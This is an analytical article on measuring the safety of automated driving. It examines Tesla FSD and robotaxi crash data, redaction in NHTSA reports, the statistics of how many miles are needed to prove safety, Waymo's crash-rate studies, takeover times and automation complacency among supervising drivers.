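Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD if the system was active within the five seconds before impact. Suppose FSD enters a junction on red, the driver takes over and brakes, and a crossing car hits the stationary Tesla six seconds later. Tesla would count this as a crash under manual driving. The federal 30-second window would include it, along with some crashes that FSD had nothing to do with. Tesla could show how much the choice of window matters by publishing its figures for both.

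Tesla considers its strongest evidence to be a comparison of Teslas on FSD with Teslas that people drive manually. All the cars transmit crash data in the same way, so the comparison avoids the mismatch between counting crashes by airbag deployment and counting them by towing. It also removes much of the age difference. Koopman calculates a much smaller benefit from these figures: 8.9 million miles per major collision on FSD and about 5 million in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, a ratio of 1.8.

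Even this ratio could come entirely from where people use FSD. Suppose that 20% of all miles are difficult and have five times the crash rate of the other 80%. Manual driving across both kinds has an average rate of

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8,

measured in multiples of the rate on easy miles. If drivers used FSD only on the easy miles, it would appear 1.8 times as safe even if it had no effect at all. Koopman notes reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, and according to Reuters, research shows that drivers often avoid driver-assistance systems in complicated traffic. Nobody has published enough data to show how much of the 1.8 this explains. Koopman himself thinks a fair comparison might show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving, or might not.

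The more recent crash counts are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Motorhead counts 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a rise of about 170% over the year before, and Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles. The non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. If non-highway miles have three times the crash rate of highway miles, roughly the ratio in Tesla's US baseline, this shift would raise the overall rate by only about 7%, too little to explain a large deterioration. However, the 950 crashes appear to include those on Autopilot, so dividing them by FSD miles would overstate FSD's crash rate.

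Even if the comparisons were fair, none of these figures would give the software's failure rate. A collision rate measures λmc, which depends on both how often the software fails and how often drivers miss the failures. If missed failures were equally likely to end in a crash, FSD that failed once in 10,000 miles with drivers who missed one failure in 1,000 would have the same crash rate as software that failed once in a million miles with drivers who missed one in ten.

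### Missing crashes and hidden details

Some crashes may be missing from the data. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that Tesla described limits in its internal data and labelling that kept it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes that this "could have led to under-reporting" during parts of the period it studied. The document concerns crashes in glare, dust and similar conditions, so it does not show that red-light crashes are missing too, but the same limits may also have affected the identification of crashes at junctions.

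In the same document, NHTSA mentions a fatal crash on 28 November 2023 that Tesla did not report until 27 June 2024. The order's deadline runs from when the company learns of a crash, so the delay may not have breached it. Tesla said it had heard about the New Jersey crash of August 2026 through the media, although it also had data from the car.

Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data because the car was too badly damaged. An automatic count is therefore most likely to miss the worst crashes. This omission makes Teslas look safer relative to the national average, which is based on police reports that do not depend on a working transmitter. It should affect the comparison between FSD and manual driving less, because a severe crash can destroy the transmitter in either case.

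We can include under-reporting in the crash equation by adding q, the share of relevant crashes that reach the count:

C = Mλmcq.

If the six red-light crashes reported to NHTSA were only half of those that occurred, the true count would be 12. The estimated failure rate would then double from about one failure per 1.1 million miles to one per 530,000.

Redaction limits what outsiders can learn from the crashes that companies do report. A company may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Tesla withheld all three in the New Jersey case. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla also redacted why two of its cars were stationary in live traffic lanes before fatal collisions.

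Without the version name, outsiders often can't tell FSD from Autopilot or match a crash to the right miles when estimating the failure rate. They also need the written account to tell whether a Tesla hit in a junction had run a red light or another driver had. Independent researchers therefore can't count FSD's red-light crashes from the public file and must rely on the cases that NHTSA chooses to describe.

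Koopman writes that no other company redacts this much. Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal make a similar claim in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), but they cite Koopman, so it isn't independent confirmation. The order allows requests for redaction, and some details of a software version could be commercially sensitive. But NHTSA doesn't have to accept every request, and it says it will keep reviewing whether it can release more.

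### What data would identify the rate

The senators want companies to disclose their mileage, the number of cars in use, road types and the methods behind their safety claims. They also want reports of traffic violations that do not cause a crash. These disclosures would be a large improvement, but they would not identify λ for a supervised car, because a violation occurs only when the driver misses the failure. We would also need data on the failures that drivers corrected.

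Let V be the number of violations that the driver did not prevent, and I the number of *necessary* interventions, in which the car would have broken the rule without the takeover. All failures fall into one of these groups, so the rate and the driver's chance of missing a failure are

λ = (V + I) / M and m = V / (V + I).

If C is a complete count of the crashes caused by those violations, c = C/V. Counts then replace all the guesses in the earlier examples. For red lights, it would be better to replace M with the number of red lights the cars encountered with FSD engaged, counted separately for each software version.

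Tesla probably has much of the data needed to estimate the failure rate. Reuters reports that hundreds of Tesla workers review video from cars on FSD, and that screens in a Utah office displayed the miles between driver interventions. A former employee said the figure went up and down "like the stock market", without consistent improvement. But the figure may include unnecessary interventions. To find the necessary ones, engineers could replay the recordings in simulation and check whether the car would have stopped without the driver. The result would depend on how realistic the simulation was, so outside reviewers would need access to a sample of the cases.

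A search for interventions would also miss some violations, especially those the driver never noticed. A second source of reports can help estimate how many it misses. Suppose an automatic search of vehicle data finds 3,000 red-light failures, and owners separately report 20 from the same cars and period. If ten of the 20 are among the 3,000, the search has found about half of the failures, and the total is about 6,000. This estimate works only if failures that owners report are no more likely than others to appear in the vehicle data. Dramatic failures are likely to appear in both, which would make the estimated total too low.

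Reviewing a random sample of drives would avoid that problem. If the true rate were one failure per million miles, a sample of 100 million miles would contain about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. A program could pick out every approach to a red light, so nobody would need to watch all the video. Reviewers would still have to check some of the approaches the program classified as uneventful, since it might misread the same lights as the car.

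## How do driverless cars compare with human drivers, and how many miles does it take to know?

Outsiders can calculate the crash rate of Waymo's driverless cars directly, because Waymo publishes its mileage and nobody is at the wheel to correct the cars' mistakes before they turn into crashes. Waymo's researchers and an independent institute both find that its cars crash far less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because even with human drivers only about one death occurs every 92 million miles.

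### The statistical demand

In a 2016 report for RAND, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. The United States had 32,719 road deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance without a death that would match this rate at 95% confidence is

M = 3 / (1.09 × 10^(−8)) ≈ 275 million miles.

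A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Testing the rates of more common outcomes takes far fewer miles. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

Showing that a fleet is safer than people takes many more miles if the difference is modest. Suppose its true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 4.97 billion miles, we would expect 54.2 deaths with human drivers and 43.3 with the fleet. The standard deviation of the fleet's count is √43.3, or about 6.6, so the gap of 10.8 deaths is 1.645 standard deviations, just enough for 95% confidence in a one-sided test. Even then, the fleet has only about an even chance of passing, because its count will be above 43.3 about half the time. Zhao, Salako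 and colleagues (2020) quote the 4.97 billion figure from the RAND report in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

Commercial fleets drive many more miles than test fleets. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At that pace it would have reached Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million by about the middle of 2026. But that figure applies only if nobody dies in those miles and the same version of the software drives all of them.

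### Adding what engineers already know

The 275 million figure also leaves out what engineers learned about the cars before road testing began. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge in its *prior distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate.

The gamma distribution is a convenient prior for a failure rate λ. Its density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ),

and its mean is a/b. The Poisson probability of k failures in M miles is proportional to λ^k e^(−λM). Multiplying the two expressions gives another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + M in place of b. The updated mean is

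(a + k) / (b + M).

The prior therefore works like a record of a earlier failures in b earlier miles, to which we add the real ones.

Suppose an observer expects a fleet to have the human death rate but is very unsure, and so chooses a = 1 and b = 92 million miles. Before any driving, this prior gives a 63% probability that the fleet's rate is below the human one. That probability reaches 95% after 183 million miles without a death, because the prior counts as the other 92 million of the 275 million miles required. If one person dies, reaching 95% takes 343 million miles of driving. With a = 1 and b = 0, the prior adds no miles, so the fleet must drive Kalra and Paddock's full 275 million without a death.

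The weakness of this method is that nobody can really justify the exact shape of the prior. Another observer might expect the same average rate but choose a = 2 and b = 183 million miles, and would then need 252 million miles without a death instead of 183 million. The difference matters here because there are no failures on record, whereas with thousands it would hardly matter.

Zhao and colleagues deal with this by *conservative Bayesian inference*. The observer states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the death rate is no higher than some target ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest final confidence in the claim. If nobody has died, that prior puts a probability θ (the stated confidence) on the rate being exactly ε. It puts the rest on a rate just above p, the limit that the fleet is trying to prove. After n miles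 without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of it. The fleet must then drive 69 million miles if θ = 0.9, which is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, or 476 million if θ = 0.1.

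The method needs fewer miles only because it starts from 90% confidence, before any road testing, that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from backup systems simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. That confidence seems hard to justify for a fleet whose main software keeps producing basic errors. The method is also very conservative once deaths occur. With 43 deaths on record, it requires 78.9 billion miles to support a claim that the cars' death rate is 20% below the human one, while an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior requires 6.4 billion.

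### Why an update weakens the old evidence

Developers change the software long before they reach these distances. Zhao and colleagues use φ for the confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has just completed its 69 million miles. If φ is 100%, all of those miles count for the new version, and it needs no more. If φ is 99%, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death, and if φ is 80%, it needs about 170 million.

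The last figure is surprising because the old version needed only 69 million miles in total. The old version needed fewer because it started with strong evidence of its own, whereas the new one has only an 80% chance of being as good as the old one. If engineers had equally strong evidence about the new version, they could finish sooner by testing it from scratch.

Beyond a certain point, additional clean miles on the old version can increase the distance required of the new one. A very long clean record is consistent with the old version having been exceptionally good and the update having made it worse. The longer the record, the more plausible this becomes compared with the old version having been merely adequate. The same mathematics applies when a company moves unchanged software to a new city.

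Waymo's August 2025 release, which introduced the school-bus fault, shows why φ is never quite 100%, even after a long trend of improvement. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted reliability models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found the models potentially valuable for planning tests. The 2020 paper warns against using such forecasts to decide whether a car is safe. Even if cars improve on average, one update can make them much worse, and the forecast won't change until the new failures start to occur.

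### Waymo's crash record

Crashes are common enough for a meaningful comparison at Waymo's mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat ("rider-only") up to the end of January 2025. The researchers, who work for Waymo, took its crash data from reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order. They built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched to the places, types of road and types of vehicle in Waymo's service.

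Waymo's rate was significantly lower for crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo had 96% fewer of these with injuries (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with airbag deployments (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles or a single vehicle were also significantly less frequent, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

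Later figures look similar. Waymo's online safety hub lists 10 junction crashes with injuries over the 170.7 million miles to December 2025, compared with the 262 that the human benchmark would predict.

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with every crash report that operators of driverless technology filed from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases in which a human was driving, then read the remaining 736 accounts to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They judged that 159 crashes (22%) met this standard, including doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

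| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Side-on and angled collisions | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Collisions with cyclists | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
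| Crashes with non-fatal injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% below the human rate. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes, and the cyclist figure is based on three.

Nobody died in Waymo's crashes over 50 million miles, but this is only weak evidence that its cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, and at that rate we would expect 1.1 in 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have had a 33% chance of having none.

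IIHS made its own judgements, but Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage, as it did for the study by its own researchers. The preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. Jang used a language model to sort written accounts of crashes from all driverless operators into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Under the narrower of two definitions of driverless operation, which in practice selects Waymo, the share was 0.09 to 0.32 times the human one. Multiplying this by the IIHS ratio of 0.32 for all crashes suggests that Waymo has such crashes at roughly 3% to 10% of the human rate. The definitions don't match exactly, but this is close to the 4%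 that Kusano and colleagues found for injury crashes at junctions.

Jang's results are also a reason for caution about any study that relies on companies' descriptions of their own crashes. The coded data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The language model, using the written accounts, identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of those, even though it was instructed to ignore fault and consider only the point of contact. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but Teoh and colleagues worked from the same kind of text.

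Other driverless cars may not be as safe as Waymo's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's crash rates in San Francisco with that of human ride-hail drivers, using about 1 million driverless test miles for Waymo and about 750,000 for Cruise. Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate, and Cruise's was significantly higher.

### Tesla's robotaxis

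Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in late June 2025. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or 17.5 per million miles (Gioino, 2026, *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*). The 95% interval for a count of 14 is 7.7 to 23.5, so the rate could be between about 10 and 29 crashes per million miles even if the mileage estimate is exact.

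Gioino compares the count with Tesla's estimate that human drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles. At that rate, human drivers would have three or four crashes in 800,000 miles, which is the basis for the claim that the robotaxis are four times worse than people.

The mileage is uncertain. The news site Electrek extrapolated it from Tesla's financial results, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers*. Gioino describes the earlier total of 700,000 as paid miles, so it may leave out driving without passengers. If the cars had driven 1.2 million miles, the rate would fall to about 12 per million miles.

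Tesla also had safety monitors in the cars for most of the period and began removing them from some cars only in January 2026, so most of the miles behind the figure weren't driverless. The monitors may have prevented crashes, in which case the software alone would have done worse.

The crashes also differ greatly in severity. Of the five in December and January, one involved a bus while the Tesla was stationary, two happened as the Tesla reversed at 1 or 2 mph, and one involved a heavy truck at 4 mph. In the fifth, the Tesla drove straight into a fixed object at 17 mph. Tesla redacts the written accounts, so outsiders can't judge each crash as Teoh and colleagues did. If 22% of the 14 crashes were worth reporting to the police, as in the IIHS sample, that would be about three, or 3.9 per million miles, compared with 3.48 for human drivers in Austin. The share for Tesla is probably higher,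 though, because NHTSA had stopped requiring reports of some minor collisions just before the service opened.

Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids part of this problem. Waymo reported 372 crashes without a human driver in the IIHS sample, or about 7.4 per million miles before any screening for severity. That rate is below Tesla's whole interval, even though Waymo had to report more trivial contacts at the time. But Teoh and colleagues had removed incidents off public roads, and some of Tesla's reversing crashes may belong in that category. Tesla's cars probably crashed more often than Waymo's, but 14 crashes are too few to say by how much, or whether they did worse than people. Tesla's fleet has since grown to about 1,000 cars, so the January 2026 count describes a much smaller and earlier service.

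### What makes a human benchmark fair

The choice of human drivers to compare with driverless cars, including where they drive, can change the result as much as the cars' own performance. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles around San Francisco and 4.63 around Phoenix. But in an earlier edition of Waymo's safety hub, the human benchmark for serious-injury crashes was higher in San Francisco, at 0.39 per million miles, than in Phoenix, at 0.10.

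The differences in severity and in the areas covered may each explain part of this reversal. The IIHS benchmark for San Francisco includes Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo's taxis drove mostly in the city itself. Teoh and colleagues accept the mismatch because official mileage figures exist for the whole urban area, and estimating mileage for the city alone would require further assumptions.

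The types of road have to match too. Waymo's cars did not drive on freeways without a human during the IIHS study, so the researchers removed freeway crashes and miles from the human figures. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so including them would have lowered the human crash rate. Because the study excluded freeways, its result does not cover Waymo's later freeway service, where the closed-lane errors occurred.

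Unreported crashes make human drivers look safer than they are. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A company, by contrast, risks penalties if it leaves out a reportable crash. Researchers can add an estimate of the missing human crashes, but the estimate may be wrong. Alternatively, they can compare only severe crashes, which people usually report, but there are few of them. The IIHS team instead discarded Waymo's minor crashes, which required a personal judgement on every one.

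Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models with modern driver assistance. These figures imply that people in the recent models had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average driver, so newer cars explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

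Empty seats have a larger effect on injury comparisons, because about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of human ones. The driverless share rose to 44% when the automated car was occupied, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. A city that wants fewer injuries can reasonably count empty cars as a benefit, but a passenger choosing between a taxi driver and a Waymo should correct for them.

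All these benchmarks describe average human driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, and add that having a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't in itself make a fleet safe.

### How often do people run red lights?

Human drivers break basic rules too. By IIHS's count, red-light running killed roughly 1,100 people a year in the United States in the early 2020s, or one per 2.9 billion miles driven. About half of those killed were pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to go almost 9 billion miles without causing a death by running a red light to show that it does better than people on this error.

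The violations themselves are far more common. At five busy junctions in Fairfax, Virginia, in the 1990s, researchers counted about one every 20 minutes at each junction. If 1,000 cars an hour passed through each one, about three in 1,000 ran the light. The traffic figure is an assumption, and busy junctions are not typical, but a fleet that ran one red light in 100,000 would clearly run them far less often than these drivers did.

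When people run a red light, they usually do so within a second or two of it changing, because they misjudged the yellow or decided not to stop. Crossing traffic has often not started to move by then. People much less often stop at a red light and then drive on while it is still red, as some Teslas reportedly did, which can put the car in front of traffic moving at full speed. A fair comparison would have to record how long the light had been red, because an automated fleet could run fewer red lights than people overall but more that had been red for a while.

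### Fewer crashes, and errors that few people make

An automated fleet can drive better than people overall but worse at particular tasks, because its weaknesses differ from theirs. Automated cars don't get drunk or fall asleep, and they constantly monitor the vehicle in front, which may be why Waymo's cars so rarely hit it. These strengths don't help a car determine whether a row of cones closes the lane ahead.

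We can write the crash rate as a sum over the different kinds of error:

crash rate = λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + λ₃c₃ + …

where each λ is the rate of one kind of error and each c is the chance that such an error ends in a crash. The sum can be small while one of the λs is large, provided that its c is small.

Suppose a fleet has Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. It also illegally passes a stopped school bus once every 100,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of those violations ends in a crash. In 50 million miles, we would expect 500 violations and half a crash from them. The IIHS study counted 64 Waymo crashes, and chance alone puts the 95% interval for the expected count between 49 and 82. If engineers fixed the error completely, or an update made it ten times as frequent, the change in the crash rate would be too small to distinguish from chance.

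Waymo's real record fits this description, since the company reported no collisions in its school-bus recall or the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026. However often these errors happened, they would not add to its crash rate as long as none caused a collision. The studies by Kusano, Teoh and their colleagues also cover only driving before August 2025, when the school-bus fault first appeared.

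Waymo's record is strong evidence that replacing average drivers with its cars on city streets would reduce injuries. For ordinary crashes, the crash rate is largely what matters, and occasional traffic violations are a minor concern. But the crash rate is a poor guide to outcomes too rare to have appeared yet, such as hitting a child who steps out from behind a stopped bus. A clean record over 50 or even 200 million miles can't rule out a serious risk of that kind. Counting illegal passes gives much earlier warning, because they happen hundreds of times more often than crashes.

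For red lights, cities could collect such counts without relying on the companies. An enforcement camera records every car that enters the junction on red, whether a person or software is driving, and how long the light had been red. If Waymo or Tesla disclosed how often its driverless cars passed each camera, anyone could compare their violation rate with that of human drivers at the same lights.

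## How much risk does a supervising driver remove?

In a supervised car, a failure becomes a traffic violation only if the driver does not correct it in time. If drivers miss a share m of failures, they prevent a share 1 − m of the violations that would otherwise occur. For example, drivers who miss one failure in 100 prevent 99% of violations. The share m depends on how much time a failure leaves the driver, and it probably rises as failures become rarer, but the earlier method of inferring failures from crashes treated it as fixed.

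### Taking over at a red light

The driver has to notice that the car is making a mistake, understand what is wrong, and brake or steer early enough to help. Even noticing is difficult at a red light, because a car about to run the light looks just like one that has not started braking yet.

Suppose a car approaches a red light at 15 metres a second (34 mph) and normally brakes at 3 metres per second squared, starting 37.5 metres before the stop line. This time it does not brake. A driver who brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs

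15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres

to stop. That leaves about 21 metres, or 1.4 seconds, in which to notice the failure and get a foot on the brake.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews measurements of *takeover time*, the delay between an alert from the car and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The average was 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and 2.72 seconds across 520 from the research literature. With a delay of 1.14 seconds, our car would stop about 4 metres before the line. With a delay of 2.72 seconds, it would cross the line before the driver began to brake, and would stop 19 metres past it, almost on the far side of a 20-metre junction. Many drivers are much slower than average, and the averages of the individual research studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

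Braking is also easier for a supervising driver than steering. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. Those additional 3.89 seconds matter more when a car drifts into the oncoming lane, because the driver has to steer.

All these times are measured from an alert, but a car that mistakes a red light for a green one gives none. Engineers call this a *silent failure*. Even when an alert comes, it may be too late to help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that made them leave their lane, and the alerts came only about half a second before they left it.

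On the other hand, many drivers in takeover experiments were free to do something else until the alert, whereas a driver using FSD is supposed to be watching the road. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* measured how quickly people responded to a video clip of a vehicle running a red light. Group averages ranged from 0.54 to 1.79 seconds after the first visible sign of trouble, and five of the six were below 1.4 seconds. The groups were tiny, and people watching a short clip for hazards are probably more alert than someone on a familiar commute. Still, an attentive driver could often stop our car before the line, though with little time to spare.

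That margin depends on how hard the car normally brakes. If it usually brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it starts slowing 56 metres before the line, and a driver who notices that it hasn't has 2.7 seconds instead of 1.4. A system that brakes early and gently is therefore easier to supervise than one that brakes late, even if both fail equally often.

Some Teslas reportedly stopped at a red light and then drove off while it was still red. If a car accelerates from the line at 2 metres per second squared and the driver takes 1.14 seconds to brake hard, it stops less than 2 metres into the junction. If the driver takes 2.72 seconds, it travels 9.5 metres, almost to the middle. A driver who has waited at a light for half a minute may well be looking elsewhere, which makes the longer delay more likely.

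### Seeing a hazard and waiting

Even drivers who are watching the road act later when the car is driving itself. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each drove along city streets at 30 mph, twice manually and twice with automation that kept the car in its lane at a steady speed. About once a minute, a pedestrian or an oncoming car did something that was dangerous or looked as if it might become so.

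Eye tracking showed that drivers generally looked at the hazards as early with automation as without it. But for hazards that became real, they first braked or steered 0.64 to 1.05 seconds later with automation, depending on the type of event. At 30 mph, a car covers 9 to 14 metres in that time. When a pedestrian approached from the left, manual drivers typically acted about 0.6 seconds before the danger became real, and supervising drivers about 0.4 seconds after.

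The drivers waited even though the researchers had told them that the automation could not respond to hazards. A driver using FSD has a better reason to wait, because the car usually brakes and taking over at every red light would make the system much less useful. The delay could therefore be longer in a Tesla, but the experiment did not test this.

Each drive in the experiment lasted only about nine minutes. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier 40-minute experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers pressed a button when they detected a hazard. Overall, the drivers did about as well with automation as without it, but their performance declined more during the drive when the car was automated.

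### Why rarer failures are easier to miss

People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to watch it less closely than they should, which psychologists call *automation complacency*. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research that found it more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* says that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours, and that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

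Better software can therefore make supervision worse. Suppose one system fails every 100 miles and its drivers miss 0.1% of the failures. An uncaught failure then occurs every

100 / 0.001 = 100,000 miles.

A newer system fails only every 10,000 miles, but its drivers have come to trust it and miss 20% of failures. An uncaught failure now occurs every

10,000 / 0.2 = 50,000 miles.

The newer system fails one-hundredth as often as the older one but is still twice as dangerous, if uncaught failures do equal harm. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would correct the older system about 100 times a year and learn to expect its mistakes, but would encounter only about one failure a year with the newer system.

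If drivers kept missing 20% of failures, the newer system would be as safe as the older one when it failed once every 20,000 miles. If drivers paid less attention as the system improved, it would have to fail even less often to match the older one. But a system that fails less than once in 100,000 miles is safer than the older one even if drivers miss every failure. The table extends the example with invented shares of missed failures.

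| Miles between failures | Share that drivers miss | Miles between uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 71,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 167,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 1.1 million |

Research on complacency supports the middle column's assumption that drivers miss a larger share of failures as the software improves, but not the size of the increase. Better software increases the danger only if that share grows by a larger factor than the distance between failures. If the hundredfold improvement had raised the share only from 0.1% to 5%, an uncaught failure would occur every 200,000 miles, and the newer system would be twice as safe as the older one. Nobody outside the companies has the data to say which of these cases is closer to FSD.

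Experiments are unlikely to show how much risk a supervising driver removes. By the rule of three, showing that drivers miss no more than 0.1% of failures would take about 3,000 failures with no misses. If a system fails once every 10,000 miles, a participant driving at 30 mph would wait an average of 333 hours for one failure. Researchers therefore have to present failures much more often than a good system would, which probably makes their participants more watchful than real owners. However, people in a simulator are in less danger than people on a road, which tends to make them less watchful.

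An average miss rate can hide large differences between drivers. Suppose 99 drivers in 100 miss 1% of failures and the hundredth regularly sleeps at the wheel and misses all of them. The average is then about 2%, and that one driver accounts for about half of the uncaught failures, so a company could prevent about half of them by dealing with 1% of its customers.

### What crash investigations and interviews add

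Crash investigations show how supervision fails but not how often, because they start from cases where someone or something has already failed. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* cites a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its backup driver was watching television on her phone. Supervising the car was her job, so employing someone to watch does not guarantee that they will pay attention.

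NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems over the past decade, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). More than a dozen of these crashes were fatal. One of the investigations concerns a June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software (FSD) was on. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that data from the car indicate FSD was engaged but the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a road with a 30 mph limit. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, but they show that a driver's account can be partly true and still misleading.

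*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) summarises 103 interviews that Nordhoff and colleagues conducted with users of Autopilot and an early version of FSD. Some users knowingly broke the rules for using the system. Others used it in unsafe conditions because they lacked experience or did not understand its limits. The paper also describes a study of 26 professional safety drivers, who learned to take over early, braking or steering before the car made a mistake. That habit probably lowers the share of failures they miss, but it also adds unnecessary interventions.

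### The crash in Fairfield

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car with two officers inside. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reports the collision from dashcam footage and the California Highway Patrol's (CHP) account. The CHP had closed four lanes with flares and cones while officers investigated an earlier fatal crash. Both officers in the car were seriously injured. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that they left hospital the next day. Two other officers standing behind the car ran clear.

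The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was on FSD. Investigators said he was not drunk. They had not independently confirmed that FSD was active at impact, according to Digital Trends, and the CHP had not released the car's model or software version.

If the driver's account is correct, the software made a basic error by driving through the flares and cones, and the person who should have corrected it was asleep. If FSD was off, or if he had overridden it as the driver in Katy did, the crash is weak evidence of how well FSD recognises closed lanes. He had little to gain by admitting that he was asleep, but he may have had a reason to blame the car. The car's data should show which systems were active and whether anyone touched the pedals.

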